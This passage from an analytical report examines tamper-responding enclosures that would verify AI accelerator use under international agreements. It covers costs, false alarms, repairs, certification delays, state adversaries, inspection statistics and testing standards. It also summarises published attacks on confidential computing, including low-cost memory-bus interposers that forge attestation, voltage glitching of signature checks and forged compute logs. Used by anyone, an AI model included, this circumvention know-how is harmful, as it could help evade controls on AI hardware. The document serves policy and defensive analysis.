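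According to Entrust's *Hardware Security Modules*, customers worldwide have more than 100,000 of the company's nShield HSMs. With other makers' devices included, the total is perhaps several hundred thousand. But a single AI company may own as many accelerators as there are nShield HSMs worldwide. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as typical for a developer of the most advanced models.

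The best guide to yearly shipments is another statement by Huang, who said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped about six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. Nvidia apparently counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, which would make about three million accelerators. At eight per enclosure, they would need 375,000 enclosures a year, nearly four times Entrust's installed base. Companies already put tamper sensors into large numbers of cheap payment terminals, but a terminal is much smaller than a server and its meshes protect only some of its parts.

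### What an enclosure could cost

The table applies Petrie and Aarne's rough limits on extra cost to the estimated price of a B200.

| | One B200 | Eight B200s | Rack of 72 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone (estimate) | $35,000 | $280,000 | $2,520,000 |
| 1–2 per cent (typical conditions) | $350–700 | $2,800–5,600 | $25,200–50,400 |
| 5 per cent (required by regulation) | $1,750 | $14,000 | $126,000 |
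| 20 per cent (high-level political support) | $7,000 | $56,000 | $504,000 |

These allowances may be too low, because Petrie and Aarne set their goal in terms of the total cost of a data centre. If the buildings, networking and power equipment cost as much as the accelerators, every allowance doubles. But each allowance has to cover the guarantee processor, changes to the cooling, spare parts and false alarms as well as the enclosure.

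An HSM at the Luna's price would cost more than four times the 20 per cent allowance for a single B200. Shared between eight accelerators, it would add about 10 per cent to their cost, and shared across a rack, little more than 1 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the Luna's price includes software and the maker's profit on a product that sells in modest numbers, and the Luna protects a much smaller space. But it suggests that enclosing accelerators in groups would be cheaper than enclosing each one separately.

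Certification would add little to the cost of each enclosure. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000, including laboratory and consultancy fees. A developer that enclosed 100,000 accelerators in groups of eight would need 12,500 enclosures, so $200,000 would come to $16 per enclosure.

Manufacturing defects could cost more, because a larger mesh has more places for a flaw. If flaws occur at random, with an average of *D* per square metre, the probability that a mesh of area *A* has none is

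*e*^(−*DA*)

Suppose a production line leaves an average of one flaw in every 10 square metres of mesh. About 0.2 per cent of meshes the size of the PUF envelope described earlier would have a flaw. That would rise to about 10 per cent for meshes of 1 square metre, roughly enough to wrap a large server, and 59 per cent for the 9 square metres needed to wrap a rack. The maker could test small panels and join the good ones together, but each join would give an attacker another possible way in.

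### False alarms in a large fleet

HSM makers have little reason to publicise how often their devices erase keys by mistake, so the rate used here, one false alarm a year for every 100 enclosures, is only illustrative. At that rate, a bank with 20 HSMs would see one false alarm every five years on average and might regard it as bad luck.

| | 20 HSMs | 12,500 AI enclosures | 100,000 AI enclosures |
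|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 0.2 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Accelerators disabled, at eight per enclosure | None | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of replacing them | None | $35 million | $280 million |

The largest fleet in the table would lose 1 per cent of its 800,000 accelerators each year if the tamper response destroyed them. Over five years the loss would approach 5 per cent. Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept 5 per cent in extra costs under regulation, so almost nothing would be left to pay for the enclosures.

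Larger enclosures would not by themselves reduce the number of accelerators lost to false alarms. A fleet enclosed in racks of 72 would have fewer alarms, but each would destroy nine times as many accelerators as an alarm in an enclosure of eight. A rack also has more sensors and a bigger mesh, so its rate of false alarms would probably be higher.

To keep the loss down to 0.1 per cent of the accelerators over five years, the rate would have to be about one false alarm per 5,000 enclosure-years. It would be hard to show in advance that a design was that good. If a group of devices runs for *N* enclosure-years without a single false alarm, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below

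3 / *N*

To show a rate below one in 5,000, the maker would therefore need 15,000 enclosure-years without an alarm, for example 15,000 enclosures running for a year. The bank with 20 HSMs could not supply useful evidence. Even if none had a false alarm in five years, the bank could conclude only that the rate was below three per 100 enclosure-years, three times the illustrative rate. Entrust, with 100,000 devices, could measure the rate for its own products far better, but its figures would apply to smaller and cooler machines.

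All of this assumes that false alarms happen independently. In a data centre they might not, since hundreds of enclosures can share a cooling system and a power supply. If a pump failed and the temperature in a hall rose past the limit, every enclosure there could respond within minutes. A faulty firmware update could trigger enclosures at several sites. An operator can keep enough spares for the average year but probably not for such an event. The designers would have to make the sensors tolerate an accidental cooling failure but still respond if an attacker turned off the cooling.

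A milder response would reduce the cost, and could be enough for an agreement that only verifies past use. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody should investigate any that fail to report on schedule. At the illustrative rate, 100,000 enclosures would give investigators about three false tamper alarms a day to check, in addition to signals lost to network faults and power cuts.

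### Why a bank can afford to lose an HSM

A bank can easily recover from a wiped HSM because the valuable thing inside is information, which the bank can copy. Operators back up their keys and load the same keys into several HSMs. If one HSM erases its keys, the others can keep working while staff replace it, and the bank loses a device worth perhaps $30,000 and some staff time. Cloud companies sell this arrangement as a service. Azure Cloud HSM, which Whalen (2025), in *Microsoft Azure Cloud HSM is now generally available*, describes as "highly available", gives each customer a cluster of devices.

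The valuable thing in an AI enclosure is the accelerator's capacity to compute, which no backup can restore. If the accelerator is lost, the operator has to buy another, which may take months when supplies are short. Until the replacement arrives, a large training job has to run on fewer chips or use spares the operator bought in advance.

Backups would not be a safe way to replace a lost attestation key. A bank's PIN key works in any of its HSMs, but an attestation key is supposed to exist in only one device. An owner with a copy to restore after a false alarm could also load it into a computer that imitated the accelerator. The accelerator would therefore need a new key, which raises the same problem IBM faced in reviving wiped 4758s.

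A wiped accelerator that still works might have some value in the meantime, while a destroyed one has almost none. The parties to an agreement could let the owner sell the wiped one back to the manufacturer, or use it for work outside the agreement while inspectors watch.

### Repairs inside a sealed unit

Ordinary faults are another reason to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can open once the factory has closed them, but they note that the more accelerators an enclosure contains, the more likely it is that at least one will need attention. The table shows how quickly that likelihood rises, using two illustrative failure rates and assuming that accelerators fail independently.

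| Yearly failure rate of each accelerator | At least one of 8 fails within a year | At least one of 72 fails within a year | Accelerators needed for 72 to be working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | 52 per cent | About 76 |
| 5 per cent | 34 per cent | 98 per cent | About 93 |

The last column covers one of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions, to put extra accelerators in the enclosure at the start and let the system work around those that fail. Solid-state drives already do this with worn-out memory. The spares would add more than 5 per cent to the number of accelerators at the lower failure rate and about 29 per cent at the higher rate, which exceeds even the highest cost limit. Operators without enclosures also have to replace failed accelerators, but they can get each replacement when they need it, often under warranty.

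Whether spares work depends on how the accelerators connect to one another. Petrie and Aarne think spares would be simplest in systems such as Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack, where every accelerator connects to central switches and any one can drop out. Google links its own AI chips in a grid, with each chip passing data to its neighbours, so the others have to route data around a dead chip.

The alternative is to allow supervised repairs. An inspector would watch a technician open the enclosure, replace the failed part and close it again, and the enclosure would then receive new keys. At an annual failure rate of 5 per cent, 100,000 accelerators would need about 14 repairs a day, each giving a technician a legitimate reason to be inside an enclosure. Designers could reduce the number of repairs by leaving parts that wear out, such as fans, pumps and power supplies, outside the barrier, provided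 that tampering with them could not reveal the keys or change what the accelerator did.

### Batteries and shipping

An enclosure's backup battery is little used while the enclosure is running in a data centre, but the operator still has to replace the battery before it fails and triggers the tamper response. If each battery lasted five years, a fleet of 100,000 enclosures would need 20,000 new batteries a year, or about 55 a day. If technicians were late for one replacement in a thousand, 20 enclosures a year would wipe themselves, disabling the 160 accelerators inside them.

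Petrie and Aarne leave open whether the battery should be inside or outside the enclosure. Staff can change an external battery without breaking the barrier, as they apparently can with the ENFORCER R1, but an attacker can reach it too. If the battery is inside, nobody can change it, so the enclosure can last no longer than its battery. This may be less of a drawback for accelerators than for most equipment. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one arrives. But older accelerators remain useful for other work, and their owner would probably want to keep them running.

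Shipping is hard to scale up. IBM's cards are small enough to post in insulated boxes, but a full rack weighs more than a tonne and needs a temperature-controlled lorry or aircraft hold. Three million accelerators a year, packed eight to an enclosure, would mean shipping about 1,000 armed enclosures a day. If cold, heat or rough handling set off one in a thousand, the manufacturer would lose 3,000 accelerators a year before any customer had used them.

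The manufacturer could avoid most of that loss by arming the enclosure in two stages. During transport, an alarm would only make the enclosure erase its keys. The destructive response would become active after the enclosure reached the data centre and passed a check. If an enclosure erased its keys on the way, it could go back to the factory, where staff could remove the accelerators, examine them and build them into a new enclosure. But anyone who intercepted the shipment could open the enclosure and take working accelerators, free of any rules, so the parties would have to count the deliveries carefully.

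### Validation and the pace of new chips

ABI Research puts the time for a FIPS 140-3 validation at 18 to 30 months. Epoch AI estimates that a generation of accelerators stays in frontier use for 32 to 47 months after its successor appears. A maker that started validation only when the successor appeared would spend between two-fifths and nine-tenths of that period waiting for the certificate.

Much of the delay comes from queues. The AWS Nitro Card Security Engine, a security component for Amazon's servers, spent at least 377 days on the government's list of modules in process, from May 2025 to June 2026. According to sec-certs, it waited for a reviewer for 329 of those days, and the review itself and the exchange of comments with the laboratory took the other 48.

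The shortage is of staff in the validation programme. Lawlor (2025), in slides for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in the queue in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. The queue stood at 270 in July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) and had fallen to 182 by 24 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Some simpler products now move fairly quickly. SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026), and six months later the module had reached the stage of resolving reviewers' comments.

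Established HSM makers also have to wait. Two versions of IBM's 4770 were still under review for FIPS 140-3 in late November, although the card's Level 4 certificate under the old standard had moved to historical status in September. Governments that wanted AI enclosures badly enough could hire more reviewers or move the enclosures to the front of the queue. They could do less to speed up laboratory testing, which would presumably take longer for a new kind of enclosure than for another version of a familiar card.

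Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build new security features into all the leading accelerators, and 3.7 to 7.9 years before accelerators with those features displaced older ones in frontier development. An enclosure that a separate company fits around finished accelerators could arrive sooner.

An enclosure designed to the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack could be validated once and used for several generations of chips. Petrie and Aarne favour standard dimensions because they make an enclosure easier to deploy. But each generation has tended to use more power and exchange data faster, so the cooling and the connections through the barrier would need to change, and a laboratory would most want to retest those parts. The maker could simplify validation by excluding the accelerator from the certificate, as Private Machines did with the R1's server,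 but inspectors would then learn much less from the certificate.

### A security chip in every Azure server

Microsoft has shown that a company can put an HSM into every server it buys. Its April 2026 announcement, *Enforcing trust and transparency*, says that every new server in its Azure cloud contains an Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip that Microsoft designed. Kelly (2025) writes in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* that Microsoft began doing this in 2025 and that Azure has more than 400 data centres. Microsoft does not say how many chips it has installed, but at that scale the number must be large.

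The chip keeps customers' keys away from the rest of the server's software and performs the encryption and signing itself. It can also prove to a customer what hardware it is and which firmware it is running. Microsoft has published the firmware (*Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*), which is divided between separate processors for security, cryptography and fast data transfer. A guarantee processor would need many of the same functions, so the chip is good evidence that a company can mass-produce one. Petrie and Aarne also want rival states to be able to audit the guarantee processor's design, and the published firmware is some evidence that such openness is feasible.

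The chip is much weaker evidence for the enclosure. Microsoft designed it for FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which does not require a module to detect someone drilling through its wall. Kelly lists intrusion and tamper detection among the chip's features, but Microsoft describes no mesh, battery or enclosure around the server that holds the chip. The processor, memory and cables outside the chip have no more protection against a technician with a probe than those of an ordinary server. Microsoft can accept this risk because it controls its own buildings.

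False alarms from the chip's tamper detection would also do little harm. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* describes the chip as a local key cache, which holds temporary copies of keys and loses them whenever the customer's virtual machine restarts. After a false alarm, the customer would presumably only have to load the keys again from a central service, so Microsoft can run the chip in enormous numbers without worrying much about rare errors. Microsoft charges customers nothing extra for the chip, but we can't infer from this what it costs to make. Microsoft has installed the chip more widely than customers can use it, because so far they can use it only with certain types of virtual machine running Windows.

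Microsoft also installed the chip before the government had validated it. According to sec-certs, the "Microsoft HSM Cryptographic Module" joined NIST's list of modules in process on 27 March 2026. This appears to be the same chip, because Microsoft uses that name for its audit report. The module was still waiting for review in mid-June. By 24 November it was no longer named on the list, which could mean that it had passed, that Microsoft had withdrawn it, or that it was one of eight modules NIST did not display. A cloud company can take this risk with its own servers and replace the chip in the next model if the reviewers find a fault. If they found a fault in an AI enclosure after it was deployed, the accelerators inside would already be in the hands of the state they were meant to constrain.

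## How does a state that owns the chips differ from a thief attacking an HSM?

A thief who wants the keys in a bank's HSM has to get past the bank, which keeps the device in a guarded room and will replace the keys if it notices a theft. A state that has accepted limits on its AI accelerators already has the devices and employs the guards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas rules on AI chips treat the user as a possible attacker.

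| | Thief attacking a bank's HSM | State that owns the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A short visit, or a stolen unit | Unlimited, in its own buildings |
| Time | Until the bank notices and changes its keys | Years, between inspections |
| Samples | A few, perhaps already wiped | As many as it will sacrifice |
| Laboratory | Rented or borrowed | Its own |
| Insiders | One or two dishonest employees | Its own staff, and perhaps agents at suppliers |
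| Supply chain | Occasional tampering with deliveries | Possibly a role in design and manufacture |
| Units needed | Often one | From one to many thousands |

Each failed attack uses up a chip, so the number of chips an attacker has matters. A state with 100,000 accelerators could sacrifice 100 of them for about $3.5 million, at the B200 price estimated earlier. It would also have to account for them, though Petrie and Aarne note that a cheating state could report a small number of chips as lost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third volume of the flexHEG study, therefore proposes that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

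A state can also put more people on the work. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats its own government to confide in only a few employees, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in rigging its emissions tests. They think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation and thousands to an open one.

The state may help design the enclosure if the parties to an agreement develop it together. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the design towards a weakness to one kind of laser attack. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a planted flaw would be harder to spot in a physical barrier, because barrier design is a less established science than cryptography. They suggest putting one enclosure inside another,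 with each made by a different rival bloc, or having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips.

A thief can disappear after the theft, but a state that wants the benefits of an agreement has to avoid being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work that sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. A minimal adversary spends little and is very afraid of being caught, a covert adversary spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and an open adversary spends heavily and doesn't care who knows. A state could move from covert to open within a day if it decided it no longer wanted the agreement.

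### Older devices in the hands of a suspect

Several older devices are also owned or held by someone who may want to defeat them. Shopkeepers have electricity vending machines, viewers have pay-TV cards, offices have postal meters and merchants have payment terminals.

But these people all depend on an outside supplier, which can refuse to replace lost keys or cut off a customer it suspects. An accelerator needs only electricity, cooling and software, which a state can provide for itself.

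The seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material are a closer parallel, because the suspect is a state and the equipment is in its own facilities. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres, most of which already have cameras. They also cite evidence that people can defeat some older seals. A seal doesn't stop a state from using what is behind it, so it helps only if inspectors return to check it and other governments act on what they find.

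### Evidence, lost keys or a disabled chip

A thief gains little from a wiped HSM, but a state may still be able to train a model on an accelerator that has lost its keys. The designers of an AI enclosure therefore have to decide what the owner should lose by tampering with it.

| Result of tampering | What the state still has | Where it is enough | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for inspectors | A working accelerator, perhaps with its attestation key | Inspectors have access, and misuse need not stop at once | Inspectors learn of it late |
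| Loss of the attestation key | A working accelerator that cannot prove what it does | Others notice the missing reports and respond | No effect on a state that has stopped reporting |
| Permanent disablement | Scrap | The state may break the agreement openly | False alarms and sabotage |

A covert adversary fears discovery, so evidence of tampering can deter it. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) consider such evidence useful only where someone can inspect the chips and misuse does not have to be prevented immediately. An enclosure that only records tampering probably needs no battery or destructive mechanism, so a manufacturer could build it sooner.

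Losing the attestation key reveals the problem faster, because the accelerator's reports stop. Designers could also make the accelerator depend on a licence that must be renewed, perhaps every three months. An accelerator that had lost its keys could not renew its licence and would stop working when it expired. But attackers would then target the licence check. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way to defeat such checks, in which an attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip verifies the signature. A state that had already opened the enclosure would be in a good position to try this.

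Permanent disablement is the only response on the list that would restrain an open adversary. A manufacturer could add the capacitors for a voltage surge to existing designs, but antifuses would have to be part of the chip from the start. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently under a high voltage. A chip could contain millions of them and work only while they were in the right pattern. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam could quickly repair the antifuses, which would make the disablement reversible.

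A rival that learned how to trigger a destructive response remotely could also disable a country's accelerators all at once. States might reasonably refuse to install such a mechanism in chips their economies depend on, even if they accepted the rules it enforced.

### The cost of one chip and of ten thousand

Suppose that an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to carry out on each unit. The cost of defeating *N* units is

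*F* + *cN*

and the average cost per unit is *F*/*N* + *c*. The development cost includes research, equipment and the units lost in practice. The cost per unit includes labour, materials and machine time.

If the development cost *F* were $50 million, a thief who wants the key in a single HSM would have to recover the whole amount from that key. A state that opens 10,000 accelerators would spend $5,000 on development for each, about a seventh of the price of a B200.

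| Cost per unit (*c*) | Total for one unit | Total for 10,000 units | Average for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | About $50 million | $51 million | $5,100 |
| $5,000 | About $50 million | $100 million | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | About $50 million | $550 million | $55,000 |

A high development cost protects a single secret well but a fleet poorly, because the attacker can spread that cost across many devices. Doubling the development cost *F* would add $5,000 to the attacker's cost for each of the 10,000 accelerators, while raising the per-device cost *c* from $5,000 to $50,000 would add $45,000. Petrie and colleagues therefore aim to make circumvention too expensive per device to be worthwhile, which they consider somewhat easier than making it technically impossible.

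Whether opening the enclosures is too costly depends on the state's alternatives. The 10,000 accelerators would be worth about $350 million, so a state that could buy the same number without enclosures would not pay $550 million to open these. If export controls or the agreement kept it from buying any, it might pay. The model also leaves out the penalty for being caught, which could matter more to a covert adversary than the money.

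A destructive tamper response increases *c* even if it sometimes fails. Let *w* be the cost of each attempt, *s* the probability that it succeeds, and *V* the value of an accelerator destroyed in a failed attempt. Then

*c* = [*w* + (1 − *s*)*V*] / *s*

If an attempt costs $1,000 in labour and an accelerator costs $35,000, *c* is $5,000 when 90% of attempts succeed and $37,000 when half do. If the tamper response only erases keys, a state that wants secret computing power may not mind triggering it, and *c* could be as low as $1,000.

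Putting many accelerators in one enclosure lowers the state's cost of attacking each one. If an enclosure costs $50,000 to open and holds 72 accelerators, the state pays about $700 per accelerator. Large enclosures are also cheaper to build per accelerator, so designers would have to weigh that saving against the lower cost of attack.

The cost per unit also tends to fall with practice. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. These conversions did not require defeating an enclosure, but they suggest that people will set up production lines to alter accelerators when there is demand.

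### Class breaks

In a class break, such as one that exploits a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware, *c* is close to zero. If *F* is $50 million, freeing 100,000 accelerators this way would cost about $500 each, no matter how strong the enclosures were.

Sharing keys between devices also leads to class breaks, as happened with pay-TV cards. Giving each accelerator its own attestation key, as IBM does with its HSM cards, is probably the cheapest way to keep *c* high.

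Accelerators with unique attestation keys can still share other keys. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting the links between accelerators. To keep this fast, each accelerator would use one key for everything it sends, and every accelerator that receives its data would need a copy. A state that broke into one accelerator could then read or forge messages from every accelerator that sent data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender also sign occasional summaries with its private key, which the receivers would not have.

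Some rules could fail after a single break-in. Another of Petrie and Aarne's schemes limits the total computation used to train a model. Each accelerator attaches a log of the operations that contributed to its output, and the next accelerator adds its own. A state with one stolen attestation key could presumably attach a false log to a half-trained model, showing that it had used very little computation. If the other accelerators accepted the log, the state could repeat this and never reach the limit. In that case *N* would be 1, and a high *c* would help little. The scheme would need some independent check on the logs.

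A similar problem affects a proposal to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with a key derived from the intact enclosure, so that a tampered accelerator cannot run. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to unlock all its accelerators, and that a rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting each chip's calibration settings instead might work better, because one chip's settings should not suit another, but the procedure for working them out could also leak.

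Designers can also make the attacker pay *F* more than once. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack works on only some of them. Five designs that each cost $50 million to break would add $25,000 to the attacker's cost for each of 10,000 accelerators, but the makers would have to develop and test all five. New generations of accelerators also force attackers to start again every two or three years, if each one corrects the flaws of the last.

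### Server processors without enclosures

Cloud companies already sell a service, called confidential computing, that is supposed to protect customers from the owner of the hardware. The server's processor encrypts the customer's data in memory and signs a report of the software it has loaded. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for its accelerators. None of these depends on a tamper-responding enclosure around the server, and two recent attacks show how much an owner can do when there isn't one.

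Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail* in October 2025. They used an interposer, a device that fits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier estimates for such a setup were around $170,000, but theirs used ordinary parts costing less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). According to Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original ones. This works where the data can take only a limited range of values.

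The team extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines. The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the processor's attestation keys could run AI workloads without any of the protections. A customer checking remotely would still receive a valid attestation.

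The second attack alters data as well as reading it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from $159 of parts, not counting research and assembly. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device. When the processor sends a command to write new data, the interposer corrupts the command so that the memory module discards it, and blocks the module's error signal. The processor later reads the old data and decrypts it normally, because the encryption cannot check whether data is current.

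On Intel's TDX, the team discarded the writes that set up the tables controlling access to memory. This let them overwrite the record of which software a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the server, had started with. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false record, so the attacker did not have to steal the signing key. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger protection mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team's interposer was the first to alter data on DDR5, the type of memory in today's cloud servers.

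Intel and AMD both responded to *TEE.fail* by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop such attacks. SecurityWeek reported that both companies responded the same way to an attack on older DDR4 memory earlier in 2025. De Meulemeester and colleagues, who told both companies about DDRop before publishing it, dispute that physical access makes an attack unrealistic. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers, and a government can compel a provider to give it access.

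The companies' position is defensible for a customer who mainly fears hackers and trusts the provider to guard its buildings. But it means these products alone are not enough to restrain the chips' owner. AMD does make physical protection for some other chips (Amir 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), so its absence from these products is partly a commercial choice.

The DDRop researchers have already paid much of *F* in the cost model and published their circuit designs and code for anyone to use. Fitting one device to each of 10,000 servers would cost about $1.6 million in parts. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that verification based on trusted execution environments would be quick to deploy but probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. The two attacks suggest that such actors don't need to be especially well funded.

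Neither interposer would fit into an accelerator like the B200, because its main memory is inside the chip package and has no socket. The researchers instead compromised Nvidia's system through the server's main processor. An AI enclosure would therefore have to contain that processor and its memory too, or the guarantee processor would have to work without trusting the main processor.

### Tampering with thousands of chips unnoticed

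Opinion has become more pessimistic about whether the best enclosures can withstand states. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could defeat such enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could. They cite no particular break, but their judgement carries some weight because they advocate AI chip enclosures.

They also think that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide, even if the seals were imperfect. The two views are compatible, because defeating one enclosure requires a good laboratory, but defeating thousands in secret also requires repeating the work many times without leaving traces, causing unexplained gaps in service or being exposed by a disaffected employee.

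Random inspection helps because the inspectors need to find only one altered accelerator. Suppose that a state has altered a fraction *f* of its accelerators, and that an inspector who examines an altered one notices with probability *d*. If inspectors examine *n* accelerators at random, the probability that they catch the state is about

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

| Altered, out of 100,000 | Chance of noticing each one | Number examined | Chance of catching the state |
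|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 per cent | 50 | 99.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 50 | 39 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10 per cent | 500 | 99.3 per cent |
| 10 | 100 per cent | 50 | 0.5 per cent |

Even fairly poor inspectors would probably catch large-scale tampering if they examined enough accelerators. They would probably miss a handful of altered devices, so inspection would not protect a secret that the state could get from one device. The same arithmetic applies at the factory, where Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in every thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

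The calculation fails if the attack leaves no trace, because *d* is then zero and no number of inspections will help. This can happen with certified equipment, as an intruder could open the Entrust appliances without damaging the label or the box. Inspectors would also need a reliable register of the accelerators, or the state could move altered ones to a secret data centre and never show them. Aarne and Petrie propose such a register, along with location checks, tamper-resistant cameras and a log of every period in which a chip was switched off. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for secret sites, as these agencies have done for undeclared nuclear facilities.

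Time also constrains a covert operation. If one technician needed a week to open an enclosure holding a single accelerator, 100 trusted technicians would need almost two years to open 10,000. By then, some of the accelerators would be nearing the end of their use in frontier development. An attack that took an hour would remove this constraint, but nobody has published a good estimate of how long an attack would take.

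A state that broke the agreement openly could dismiss the inspectors and hire as many technicians as it could train. With 2,000 technicians, the same work would take five weeks. The other parties would know but might be unable to stop it, so the outcome would depend on the tamper response. If that response disabled the accelerator in half of the attempts, the state would end up with 5,000 working accelerators.

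## Who would test an AI chip enclosure, and against what?

No laboratory appears to offer a test for AI chip enclosures comparable to FIPS 140 testing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest creating standards similar to FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4, with additions for side channels and high-performance hardware, and routinely auditing AI chips against them. The proposal came from an August 2024 workshop and is only a few sentences long, so almost all of the standard remains to be written.

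### Drafts, programmes and a bill

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a draft of such a standard. The closest effort is Security Level 5 (SL5), a proposed standard for AI data centres that need to withstand attacks by the most capable states. NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop, alongside a standard for the lower level SL3 from the research organisation RAND. SL5's *Security Architecture* calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's processor cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. SL5's list of *Open Questions* includes whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough for the cryptography or whether data centres need "Type 1" equipment, which the US National Security Agency approves for classified information. The list also includes whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

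SL5 deals with a different attacker, a foreign state trying to get into a data centre whose owner, like a bank, wants the protection to work. Other recent documents also concentrate on protecting the data centre's owner or its customers. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that a specification from the European standards body ETSI covers matters such as isolating accelerators from one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified sites. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists guidance for AI hardware and "tiered assurance approaches" among participants' priorities but supplies neither.

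The US Chip Security Act comes closer to treating the owner as a suspect. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed a version that would require a way to check whether an exported AI chip had been illegally diverted. Site audits or location checks over a network would count. The Commerce Department would also have two years to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale", which is close to the cost per unit that Petrie and Aarne found so hard to estimate.

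The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, and it would not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The department could require stronger mechanisms within two years of completing its study. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's audits are optional and only "periodic", which could give owners time to hide evidence. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, and its final text may differ from the June amendment.

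### What the tests would have to cover

A laboratory would have to attack the enclosure while the accelerator was running, a condition that the ENFORCER R1's certificate excludes. It would need to drill and probe at full load, at idle, during sudden changes between the two, and after a cooling pump failed. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have not tested existing protections extensively on high-performance chips, and that such tests may require the chip designers' help. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. FPGAs usually give off less heat than an accelerator, so the results might carry over only partly.

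The side-channel tests would have to consider two attackers. The owner wants the attestation key, and can choose the workload and measure the power supply to try to get it. A foreign inspector may want the owner's AI model, and could look for traces of it in the signed reports. A standard that covered only the key would leave the owner with a good reason to refuse the enclosure.

Disablement needs a tougher test than zeroization does, because the owner might repair the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also mention deleting the calibration settings for a chip's data connections, releasing acid onto the silicon, and shattering it with a material that expands when heated. A state might be able to work out the deleted settings again, but it could hardly reassemble shattered silicon. The laboratory could give disabled chips to a skilled repair team and count how many the team revived.

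The laboratory would also have to measure how often the mechanism fails to go off. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, 300 trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. At $35,000 per B200, the trials would destroy $10.5 million of hardware, although the maker could reduce this loss by using accelerators that had already failed its quality checks.

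Resistance across many units is harder to test because attackers improve with practice. In manufacturing, the cost of a repeated task often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number completed doubles. If the first break-in costs *c₁* and each doubling multiplies the cost by *r*, the *n*th costs

*cₙ* = *c₁* × *r*^(log₂ *n*)

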